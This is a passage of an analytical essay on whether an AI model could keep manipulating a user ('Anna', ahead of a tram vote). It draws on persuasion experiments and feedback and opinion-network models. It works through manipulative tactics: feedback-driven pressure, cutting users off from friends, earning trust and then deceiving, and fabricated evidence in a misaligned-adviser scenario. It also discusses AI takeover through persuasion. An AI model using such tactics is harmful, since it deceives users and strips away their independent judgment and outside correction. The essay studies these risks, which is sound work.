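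One critic offered peer pressure as a counterexample. At a party, one person urges a friend to have a beer, others join in, and soon the whole group is chanting. Each push leads to more pushing, so $k$ in the equation is negative. If other people add half of the movement they see, $k$ is −0.5 and the original push has twice its direct effect. If they add all of it, there is no stable point, and the effect grows until something else stops it. Social movements and the enforcement of social norms can work like this too. The critic added that much persuasion is neither opposed nor amplified by other people, as when someone ignores an advertisement and nobody responds.

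Pressure probably provokes resistance from some observers and support from others. The opponents of the "yes" side had reason to resist because they stood to lose their bets, whereas drinkers at a party have reason to encourage drinking because they want company. If Anna's brother hears the assistant's claims about the tram, he may argue with her, but a residents' group that already dislikes the tram may repeat them. An assistant that affects which people Anna spends time with could therefore change the sign of $k$ as well as the size of $u$.

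### Correction and warning

The best direct evidence that other sources can undo AI manipulation comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments they allowed it to lie. They checked the theories from the first three experiments and found that about nine in ten were false.

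In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief in the theory began at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, so on average the chatbot was no less persuasive when it lied. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a second chatbot conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, and after the correction it ended 3.2 points below where it had started. Corrections also reversed the effect in a later experiment with four newer models.

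This is a strong result, because the correction more than removed the kind of false beliefs one would worry about. But the conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came at once from a source that had a record of the whole conversation and could answer every false claim in it. Anna's brother, by contrast, would hear some odd remarks about the tram weeks later and would have to guess where they came from. The correction also came last, which Chong and Druckman's later experiments suggest is an advantage in itself. The experiment does not show what would happen if the first chatbot came back the next day.

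Some manipulation also leaves few false claims to correct. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In the two experiments without that instruction, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points. A friend who checked such claims one at a time would find most of them true.

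Participants also did not notice that anything was wrong. They rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them, thought its arguments were better, and judged the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both conversations, but more after the misleading one. People who don't notice manipulation are unlikely to ask anyone for help.

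The last experiment suggests another reason why others may not notice either. Participants wrote a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they argued for the theory, but the share of participants who would post in support of it rose by less than nine percentage points with each model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. (The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions.) Costello and colleagues find this encouraging because people seem reluctant to spread new beliefs. But if people keep a new belief to themselves, their friends can't correct it, though they may tell people close to them things that they would not post.

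A warning avoids some of these problems because it can come before the manipulation and doesn't require knowing the particular claims. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that such systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The chatbot then tried to change the participant's view, on housing policy in one experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the other.

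The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. Without the warning, views moved an average of 8.4 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position. That figure may overstate how persuasive the chatbot was, because it nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the second time. If this caused part of the movement, the warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them more careful in the conversation without putting them off AI.

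In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. A rational Bayesian could use that to discount its arguments more precisely, but Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the effects of the two warnings. Perhaps the chatbot's side was obvious after a few messages anyway, or perhaps a warning makes people generally cautious and they don't work out how much to discount.

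About half the effect remained despite the warning, and the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. Nobody knows whether a warning that Anna read in January would still make her cautious in June, after five months of useful answers. Repeating the warning might help, or she might learn to skip it. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as belief in conspiracy theories.

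Opponents can also reduce a chatbot's influence by attacking its reputation, which saves them from rebutting each claim. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested such attacks and found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But the method works equally well against honest sources, so an assistant could use it too, by suggesting to Anna that the tram company controls the local newspaper.

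### What opposition needs in order to work

All of this protects Anna only if someone notices that her views are changing for bad reasons, disagrees with the new views, and can reach her. Suppose, for illustration, that in any month each of these conditions has an even chance of being met, given that the ones before it are. Someone then corrects her in one month out of eight. The chance of at least one correction over a year is $1 - (7/8)^{12}$, or about 80%, but the chance of one in the last month before the vote is only 12.5%. If the effect of a correction fades and the assistant keeps manipulating her, the chance in that last month matters more.

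The three conditions can also fail together. A persuader who deceives one person usually leaves that person's friends unaffected, and they can see that something is wrong. But an assistant that talks to the whole city may have told Anna's brother the same things about the tram. He would then notice nothing odd, and if he did talk to her about it, he would probably agree. Whether a group corrects or spreads a false belief depends partly on how many of its members already share it. Fixed sources, such as a committed campaign, help correct it because they are harder to win over.

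Other people have a harder time reaching Anna as she spends more time with the assistant and less with them. Cults and abusive partners often cut their victims off from friends and family, presumably because they are the people most likely to object. An assistant wouldn't have to forbid contact. If Anna found it easier to ask the assistant about the tram than her brother, he would have fewer chances to disagree.

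Even an opponent who notices the manipulation and reaches the person targeted may lose the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats even expert human persuaders in written conversation. Anna's brother has advantages that such a contest leaves out. She has known him all her life, he can take her for a ride on the existing line, and she will still have to face him at dinner after the vote. But he has a job and children, so he won't talk to her about trams every day for a year.

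## The view that a persistent manipulator can correct for drift

Anna's assistant can keep trying to influence her until the vote. If a new commute makes her keener on the tram in the fifth month, or her brother changes her mind in the eighth, the assistant can find out within days and try again. People who think sustained manipulation is feasible add that a manipulator can achieve some aims even if Anna's opinion doesn't last, and that one with many users doesn't need to persuade Anna in particular.

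### What the chaos argument would also rule out

According to the chaos argument, even a superintelligent system can't plan far ahead, because prediction has limits. Critics object that the same reasoning would rule out long-term planning by people, who plan years ahead and often succeed, including with plans about other people. For example, parents who want a bilingual child can't predict what she will say at breakfast, but they can be fairly confident that she will become bilingual if they keep speaking two languages to her for ten years.

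AI Impacts anticipated this objection. It wrote that its argument about brains "might feel like it proves too much" and accepted that some behaviour is predictable. To conclude from this that AI faces a low limit, a sceptic would also have to argue that people have already found most of the regularities that help with planning, leaving little for a more intelligent system to discover. The critics think this is very hard to show, partly because it would also imply that human progress is nearly over.

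The extra premise isn't absurd for persuasion, though. People have competed to influence each other for as long as they have had language, so they may have found a larger share of the regularities in persuasion than in mathematics. But even if the premise is true, it only means that an AI system couldn't manipulate people much better than the best human manipulators can, and Anna may not be safe from them.

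The critics also point out that someone can control a chaotic system without predicting what it would do if left alone. A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, is a standard example of chaos, yet it stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. In the simpler case of a single light rod 20 cm long, a weight on the end will balance above the support if the support moves up and down by 1 cm either way more than about 32 times a second. The motor driving the support doesn't need to measure where the pendulum is, because it acts much faster than the pendulum can fall.

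The nearest human equivalent to the pendulum example would be a message repeated all day, regardless of what the listener thinks of it. Unlike a pendulum, Anna could get bored or switch the assistant off. So the example shows that unpredictable things can be controlled, but it doesn't show that people can be.

### Correcting instead of forecasting

Even in a game as chaotic as pinball, good players can keep control of the ball. According to a footnote in *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the forum version of Heninger's essay, professionals catch the ball with the flippers and then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. They avoid the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. One critic says professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to go on.

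In the discussion of the essay, a commenter argued that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for each other. Fusion reactors, for example, hold an extremely unstable plasma in place with simple control systems that react very quickly. In another reply, to Heninger and Johnson, a commenter accepted that chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said that nobody should expect to do so.

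A manipulator in daily contact with someone needs to predict only as far as the next conversation. Even if the assistant's errors about Anna's beliefs doubled every week, they would grow by only about 10% in a day. Each time she told it what she thought, it could replace its old estimate. If she changed jobs, it would only have to notice the change afterwards and choose a different argument.

However, engineers know which way a magnet will push a plasma, while an argument may move Anna away from the view it supports. If the assistant misjudges this, feedback will lead it to push harder each time she resists, driving her further away. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, so this mistake may be common. The assistant could learn from it only if it could tell that its own message had caused her reaction, and not something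 she read that morning.

Feedback also requires access to the person. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the American midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand people targeted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

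This is a serious obstacle for a stranger, but much less of one for an assistant that Anna chooses to consult. Still, she could switch to a rival assistant or lose interest. The developer might also replace the model several times in a year, and the plan could continue only if each new model had the same aim and could see the earlier conversations.

The assistant must also observe her accurately. The tests by Li and colleagues suggest that current models often miss changes that users don't mention. It is also unclear how much a manipulator gains from knowing its target. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models, in which tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics did little, while adding more facts made the models more persuasive. But people's beliefs hardly drift within one conversation, so the experiment does not show whether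 tracking someone's changes would help over a year.

Anna's replies may also differ from what she will do. She might agree with the assistant about the tram because she wants to get back to her tax return. If the assistant adjusted its messages to get more of this agreement, it could become very good at changing her replies without changing her vote.

Finally, the person being manipulated has to keep trusting the manipulator. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* imagines a politician whose AI adviser is usually right. When the politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state ended up having to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely says that a longtime human adviser is secretly disloyal. Over the next month, a think tank report and a flood of constituents' emails seem to confirm this, but AI fabricated the report and some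 of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician would have to be suspicious all the time, because the AI needs to succeed only occasionally, on decisions that matter to it.

The scenario assumes that AI systems do every remote job better than people, that there are no safeguards, and that different systems may collude. One commenter objected that human advisers already have biases, such as exaggerating the threats in their field, and that democracies have survived them. The reply was that human advisers reach few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking themselves. The commenter then agreed that people would be tempted to defer to such capable systems on every question of strategy, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion, since people would defer because the systems were competent.

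An assistant that relies on a reputation for being right can't often lie to Anna about things she can check. It can earn her trust with the recipes and train times she checks every day, then use that trust to mislead her about passenger forecasts for a line that nobody has built. Deception doesn't necessarily reduce trust, since participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues trusted AI more after a chatbot had misled them. But they had not yet discovered the deception, and if Anna discovered even one, that could end a plan that depended on talking to her every day.

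### Goals that need no lasting belief

A manipulator who wants a signature, a password or a transfer of money needs agreement to last only until the person acts. If Anna sends money to a campaign against the tram on Monday evening, and her opinion drifts back by Tuesday so that she regrets it, the campaign still has her money. Even the vote is like this, because the assistant needs her to oppose the tram only on the day she votes.

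Hackenburg and colleagues at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have measured how much a single conversation can change people's views and how little of that change lasts. Their *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted to an AI about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

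The AI systems did better than every group of human persuaders, including winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers who had each held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies and were paid to research them, and the best persuaders in each skilled group won prizes of up to £1,000.

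| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters tried again after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They produced a change of 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. These limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12, so most of its advantage probably came from how much information it could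 supply. Participants were poor at noticing false information, and whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

Participants had only one conversation about each policy, so these results don't test feedback, but they do show how the effect of a single attempt fades. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. An assistant that spoke to Anna once in the first week would therefore have little effect on her view by the time of the vote.

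The fourth experiment measured an action. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave, though the charity still had the money from the first round.

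In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about larger donations from requests for fractions of a pound. People can give away a £1 bonus without much thought, but would probably want to think before transferring their savings.

Institutions can also protect individual decisions. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that prisoners generally can't talk their way out, even though prison security is imperfect. A guard knows that the prisoner wants to escape and usually can't release him without someone else's help. Banks use the same idea when they require two people to approve a large payment. A compulsory delay also helps, because beliefs drift. If Anna must wait two weeks before a large transfer goes through, the effect of one conversation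 has time to fade and her brother has time to hear about the transfer. But the assistant could keep talking to her during those two weeks, and most of what people do in a day has none of these protections.

### Small advantages and many targets

A manipulator may not need to be much more persuasive than a good salesperson if it can make enough attempts. In a city with 200,000 voters, an assistant that changed the mind of one voter in a hundred would change 2,000 votes, and it would not need to know which ones. It could also concentrate on the people who responded and give up on those who drifted away, which is a kind of feedback across a population.

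A manipulator could also target a few people in important positions. If an AI system approached 300 officials and had an independent 1% chance of making a lasting ally of each, it would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Drift can even help a manipulator who can wait. Supporters of this argument note that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI system could wait too. They add that he and other revolutionaries pursued power so deliberately that luck can't explain all of their success.

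Some sceptics reply that other people quickly notice an easy way to gain power and respond, as traders do in an efficient market. The risk of detection also grows with repeated attempts, which supports their view. If each approach to an official also had a 1% chance of leading to a report to the security services, the AI system would have a 95% chance of being reported at least once. Powerful people have staff and rivals who watch for undue influence, and there are too few powerful people for random drift in their beliefs to average out. Ordinary voters are easier to reach and more predictable as a group, but a campaign that reaches all of them is hard to hide.

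Forethought's assessments give some idea of AI's current advantage. In October 2026, Linch put AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and movements, between that of a median person and that of a median professional. Laboratory results suggested a higher level, but Linch gave more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world. However, an experiment on Reddit provided some evidence of greater ability. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a forum where users invite others to change their minds, and the accounts were more successful than about 98% of human users. The accounts also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor.

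Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, gives a five-step argument for concern. AI persuasion is already within the human range. It could go well beyond the best humans, and may do so soon. Many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take over depend on it. Even without a takeover, it could spread false beliefs or lock in preferences that people would have rejected on reflection. So people should do much more to counter it.

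Linch imagines a superhuman persuader as substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, with similar advantages in diplomacy or in founding a religion, rather than as a hypnotist. By December, Linch ranked AI's persuasive ability in the laboratory between that of professionals and the best humans, but its ability in the real world still between that of ordinary people and professionals. Linch had also come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI research was fully automated.

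The second step is the least certain, because a system that has reached the human range may not go far beyond it. Hackenburg and colleagues provide some support for this step, since none of their 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average. But an advantage that comes from writing faster may not grow much further, because Anna can read only so much.

### Influence that serves the person's interests

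So far, Anna has had a false belief or made a decision she would regret, which her surroundings could correct. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is good for them and show them true evidence of it. A sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly persuasive in this way without psychological tricks, because it could find better deals than anyone else.

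Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys shares from sellers and resells them to buyers, keeping a small part of the price. Lyndon Johnson did something similar as Democratic leader in the US Senate. The party's leaders had almost no formal power, and senators received committee seats largely by seniority, which often left them with seats they didn't want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades, and gained influence over senators by arranging exchanges that gave them committees they valued more. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but kept trading with him because the deals were good for them.

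An assistant could do the same for Anna. Suppose it finds that an express bus would shorten her commute more than the tram would, and that the city can afford only one of them. It shows her the timetables and introduces her to neighbours who want the bus. If all this is true, she has good reasons to vote against the tram, and she becomes surer of her opinion the more she checks them. Her brother might disagree, but he would find no mistake to correct. Drift could still undo the result by changing her interests. If she moved to a street beside the planned tram line, the assistant would have to find her another deal or lose her vote.

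It is doubtful whether this counts as manipulation. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and the assistant has done that if it tells Anna everything relevant. It would be manipulating her if it left out that the bus will stop running at 7 pm, or hid a purpose that would have made her refuse the deal. Johnson did not rely only on rational persuasion. Senators knew that he might withhold favours if they displeased him, and philosophers count this kind of pressure as one of the main forms of manipulation. The argument therefore makes a strong case that AI could have lasting influence, but a weaker one that it could sustain manipulation.

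Honest deals can still be dangerous. Binder notes that everyone who accepts one may gain from it and still prefer that the AI not become so powerful. Someone who refuses bears all the disadvantages of refusing but does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competition between AI systems might help, because rivals would have to offer better terms and another AI could negotiate on the user's behalf. But the system that found the best deals could use its gains to find even better ones, and might eventually outcompete its rivals.

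## Models of how much influence survives drift

Whether the assistant can keep Anna opposed to the tram depends on how fast its influence fades, how much her opinion wanders by chance, and how well it can correct for both. A very simple model contains all of these:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the difference between Anna's opinion in week $t$ and her baseline, in points on a 100-point scale, with positive values meaning she is more opposed to the tram. Her weekly retention, $a$, is the share of that difference that remains a week later. The assistant's push that week is $u_t$, and $w_t$ is the drift from everything else, such as news, friends and her commute.

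Suppose that $w_t$ is random with a mean of zero and an SD of 2, so it moves her by less than two points in about two weeks out of three. Suppose also that her baseline is 8 points on the pro-tram side of neutral, so she votes against the tram only if $x$ is above 8 on the day of the vote. These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for one person and one assistant over a year.

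### Opinions that return to a baseline

If $a$ is 0.9, Anna loses a tenth of any displacement each week, and after $n$ weeks a share $0.9^n$ of a one-off push remains. A push of 10 points leaves 3.5 after ten weeks, 0.6 after 26 and 0.04 after a year. Real effects fade at roughly this rate. If the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded at a constant rate, $a$ would be between about 0.92 and 0.96.

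Now suppose the assistant pushes by one point every week. After three weeks, Anna has moved by $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ points, and after many weeks by

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a} = 10$$

The total levels off at 10 points because she then loses one point a week, the same amount the assistant adds. She reaches 6.5 points after ten weeks and 9.4 after 26. If she retained 0.95 of the total each week instead of 0.9, the same weekly push would level off at 20. The calculation is correct only if the fiftieth push moves her as much as the first, which can be checked only with field data.

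The effects of chance events level off too. Each week, the variance $V$ (the square of the SD) shrinks to $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of its previous value, and that week's drift adds $2^2 = 4$. The variance settles where $V = 0.81V + 4$, which gives a variance of about 21 and an SD of 4.6. If the drift follows a normal distribution, Anna has a 4% chance of voting against the tram when the assistant does nothing. A 10-point push in the first week leaves this chance at 4%, but a year of weekly one-point pushes raises it to 67%.

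A single push of 10 points on the eve of the vote would also raise it to 67%. When opinions return to a baseline, most early persuasion fades before the vote, and about two-thirds of the year-long campaign's effect comes from its last ten weeks. The sceptics are therefore right that the assistant can't settle Anna's vote in January, but it doesn't need to if it still has access to her in the final weeks.

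### Random wandering and feedback

If $a$ is 1, the effects of pushes and chance events don't fade. After 52 weeks, the variances of the chance events add up to $52 \times 4 = 208$, which gives an SD of 14.4 points. Even without the assistant, she now has a 29% chance of opposing the tram when she votes. A 10-point push in the first week raises this to 56%, so the assistant still can't be sure of her vote. If it gave the same push to a million people like her, and chance events affected each of them independently, it would gain about 266,000 votes.

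Feedback greatly improves its chances with Anna herself. Suppose the assistant wants to hold her at 15 points, asks her each week what she thinks, and pushes by half of the remaining gap:

$$u_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(15 - x_t)$$

Each week, the gap is half of what it was the week before, plus that week's drift. The variance of the gap is a quarter of its previous value plus 4, so it settles at 5.3, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3 instead of 14.4. Anna's chance of voting against the tram is 99.9%. Once she is near the target, the push averages less than one point a week, in either direction. A sixteenth of any shock remains after four weeks.

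The same rule works less well when Anna returns to a baseline. With $a$ at 0.9, she would settle at 12.5 points, where the weekly loss equals the weekly push. The assistant could hold her at 15 by aiming for 18, but it would have to keep pushing by an average of 1.5 points a week.

All this assumes that the assistant knows exactly what Anna thinks. If its readings of her opinion are wrong by a random amount with an SD of 10 points, it will often push in response to its own mistakes, and the SD of her opinion rises from 2.3 to 6.2. Correcting only a fifth of the apparent gap each week would reduce the SD of her opinion to 4.7, which is about the best any rule could achieve with such poor readings. Random measurement errors therefore weaken the feedback, but her chance of voting against the tram would still be about 93%.

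Consistent errors do more damage. If Anna always sounds 10 points more opposed to the tram than she is, out of politeness, the assistant will stop pushing when her real displacement is only 5 points. Her chance of voting against the tram then falls to about 10%, even though her answers suggest that the plan is working perfectly. Asking her more often wouldn't help, because every answer would contain the same error.

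Acting on old information can be worse than acting on none. Suppose the assistant pushes by half the gap that existed three weeks earlier and ignores the pushes it has made since. It keeps pushing after she has reached the target, then keeps pulling her back after she has returned, and these overcorrections grow over time. This is a serious risk for systems that miss changes in a user, as the models in HorizonBench often did. An assistant could avoid this by keeping track of its own pushes or by correcting more gently.

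A manipulator can also push Anna only so far in a week, since she has limited time and may stop listening. Suppose this limit is one point. If her retention is 0.9, the assistant can't hold her more than 10 points from her baseline on average, however well it observes her. If her retention is 1 and a pro-tram campaign moves her two points a week the other way, she will move a point a week towards the campaign's side even if the assistant pushes as hard as it can. The limit also makes late shocks important. If a pleasant ride on another city's tram moves her by 15 points, the assistant would need 15 weeks to undo the change, so if the ride happened four weeks before the vote, 11 points would remain.

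### Change that reinforces itself

If $a$ is 1.1, any displacement grows by a tenth each week, as might happen if opposing the tram led Anna to spend more time with other opponents. A one-off push of one point grows to $1.1^{26}$, or about 12 points, in half a year. But the effects of chance events grow at the same rate and accumulate. By week 26 the SD from drift is 52 points, so the push raises the chance that Anna is on the assistant's side of her baseline only from 50% to 59%. An early push of 10 points would raise it to 99%, because it is much larger than the chance events that follow.

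The following table compares the three kinds of drift after 26 weeks. In the last column, the assistant pushes by half the gap it observes.

| Weekly retention | Effect of a one-off push of 1 | Effect of a push of 1 every week | SD without feedback | SD with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 26 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 | 12 | 109 | 52 | 2.5 |

An effect of 109 points is impossible on a 100-point scale, so self-reinforcement has to weaken eventually. But the last column shows that feedback works about equally well in all three cases if the assistant can push hard enough. If it can push by at most one point a week and retention is 1.1, it could lose control completely. Once chance has carried Anna more than 10 points to the wrong side of her baseline, her opinion moves further from the baseline by more than a point a week, and the assistant can't bring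 her back without a lucky shock.

### Friends and fixed sources

So far, $w_t$ has included Anna's friends as a source of random drift, although they may hold consistent views and she may influence them in turn. The standard way to model this is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who proposed it in 1974. As *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) explains, people in DeGroot's model repeatedly average the opinions of those around them. If $x_j$ is person $j$'s opinion and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives it, then

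$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Each person's weights add up to 1. A fixed source gives all its weight to its own opinion.

Let 1 stand for complete opposition to the tram, which is the assistant's position, and 0 for complete support. Anna gives a weight of 0.2 to the assistant and 0.8 to her friends. If her friends stay at 0, her opinion $A$ settles at $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$ and stays there even if the assistant keeps arguing for ten years.

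Friends usually listen as well as talk, though. Suppose that they give half their weight to Anna and half to a newspaper fixed at 0. Their opinion $F$ settles at $0.5A$, so

$$A = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5A = 0.2 + 0.4A, \quad\text{and}\quad A = \frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.33$$

The assistant now has more influence without talking to anyone new, because Anna passes on some of what it tells her and then hears it back from her friends.

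If the assistant also talks to the friends, and they give it a weight of 0.2, Anna 0.4 and the newspaper 0.4, then $F = 0.2 + 0.4A$. Substituting gives $A = 0.2 + 0.8(0.2 + 0.4A) = 0.36 + 0.32A$, so $A$ is about 0.53. Anna now leans against the tram, although she and her friends each give the assistant only a fifth of their weight.

Finally, suppose that nobody reads the newspaper, and the friends divide their weight equally between Anna and their own current opinion. They settle wherever she does, so $F = A$ and

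$$A = 0.2 + 0.8A, \quad\text{so}\quad A = 1$$

Anna ends up agreeing with the assistant completely. The same would happen if she gave it a weight of 0.01, since $A = 0.01 + 0.99A$ also has 1 as its only solution.

| What influences Anna's friends | Anna's final opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing, as they are fixed at 0 | 0.20 |
| Anna (0.5) and a newspaper fixed at 0 (0.5) | 0.33 |
| The assistant (0.2), Anna (0.4) and the newspaper (0.4) | 0.53 |
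| Only Anna and each other | 1 |

The last result is less alarming over a limited period. If everyone starts at 0 and updates once a week, Anna gets halfway to the assistant's position in about nine weeks when she gives it a weight of 0.2. When she gives it a weight of 0.01, she gets there in nearly four years, long after the vote.

In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) proved a general version of these results. In their model, people meet at random, and each meeting moves one person part of the way towards the other's opinion. A person's average opinion in the long run is a weighted average of the positions of the fixed sources that can reach them, directly or through others, and does not depend on anyone's starting opinion. If all of those sources hold the same position, the person's opinion converges to it with probability one.

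We can find the weights by tracing an opinion back to its origin. In the second example, the trail starts at Anna and leads to the assistant with probability 0.2. Otherwise it leads to her friends, and from there to either the newspaper or back to Anna, with equal probability. The probability that it ends at the assistant is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.4^2 \times 0.2 + \dots$, which is a third, as before. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) compares the model to an electrical circuit, in which the fixed sources set the voltage at certain points and everyone else's opinion is the voltage where they are.

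So other people protect Anna only as far as they are anchored to something the assistant doesn't control. If her friends get their views of the tram just from each other and from her, even a hundred of them will only slow the assistant down. But a single friend who reads the city's accounts limits how far it can ever move her. Facts such as the cost of the line and the length of Anna's commute are also anchors, because they stay the same whatever the assistant writes and influence anyone who checks them. A newspaper that gave even a small weight to the assistant's views, and otherwise only repeated its own past views, would not be an anchor, because it would slowly move to the assistant's position and take its readers with it.

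Even good anchors may not determine what Anna thinks on a particular day. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a person who meets two sources equally often, one fixed at 0 and the other at 1, and moves halfway towards the source at each meeting. That person's opinion averages 0.5 but never settles. In the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.29. If each meeting moved them only a tenth of the way, the standard deviation would be 0.11. For yes-or-no opinions, *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that even a few fixed sources can prevent a stable majority from forming.

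Which friends Anna has may also matter less than one would expect. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in large networks where opinions mix quickly and few links lead to fixed sources, each source's average influence is nearly the same for most people. In such a city, Anna's long-run average opinion would depend mostly on how the assistant's reach compared with that of the newspapers and campaigns, not on whether her brother was well informed.

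### People who keep some of their original opinion

DeGroot's model exaggerates people's flexibility, because Anna's reasons for liking trams have no lasting effect unless other people share them. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a permanent attachment to one's original opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is person $i$'s stubbornness, the weight they always give to the opinion they started with. This works like a private fixed source. In the example without a newspaper, where Anna ended at 1, suppose that she and her friends each started at 0 and had a stubbornness of only 0.1. Then

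$$F = 0.9(0.5A + 0.5F), \quad\text{so}\quad F \approx 0.82A$$

and $A = 0.9(0.2 + 0.8F)$, which gives $A \approx 0.44$. A small attachment to their old views protects the whole group, because each member also anchors the others. This is the network version of retention below 1, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that the original opinion stays available for years, whereas Anna might forget why she liked trams.

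In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) use this model to study a less visible kind of influence, in which an AI system edits what people write to each other. They told nine language models to improve or draft social media posts while preserving the original meaning. The models still moved the posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

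In the mathematical version, a person with opinion $x$ appears to others to hold the opinion $mx + (1-m)\nu$. The number $\nu$ (nu) is the position towards which the AI pulls every text, and $1-m$ is the strength of the pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the AI then acts like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and, as among friends who influence each other equally, that the weights others give to each person add up to 1. The population's final average opinion $\bar{x}$ then satisfies

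$$\bar{x} = \lambda\bar{x}(0) + (1-\lambda)\left[m\bar{x} + (1-m)\nu\right]$$

where $\bar{x}(0)$ is the original average, and the total shift is

$$\bar{x} - \bar{x}(0) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times (1-m)\left(\nu - \bar{x}(0)\right)$$

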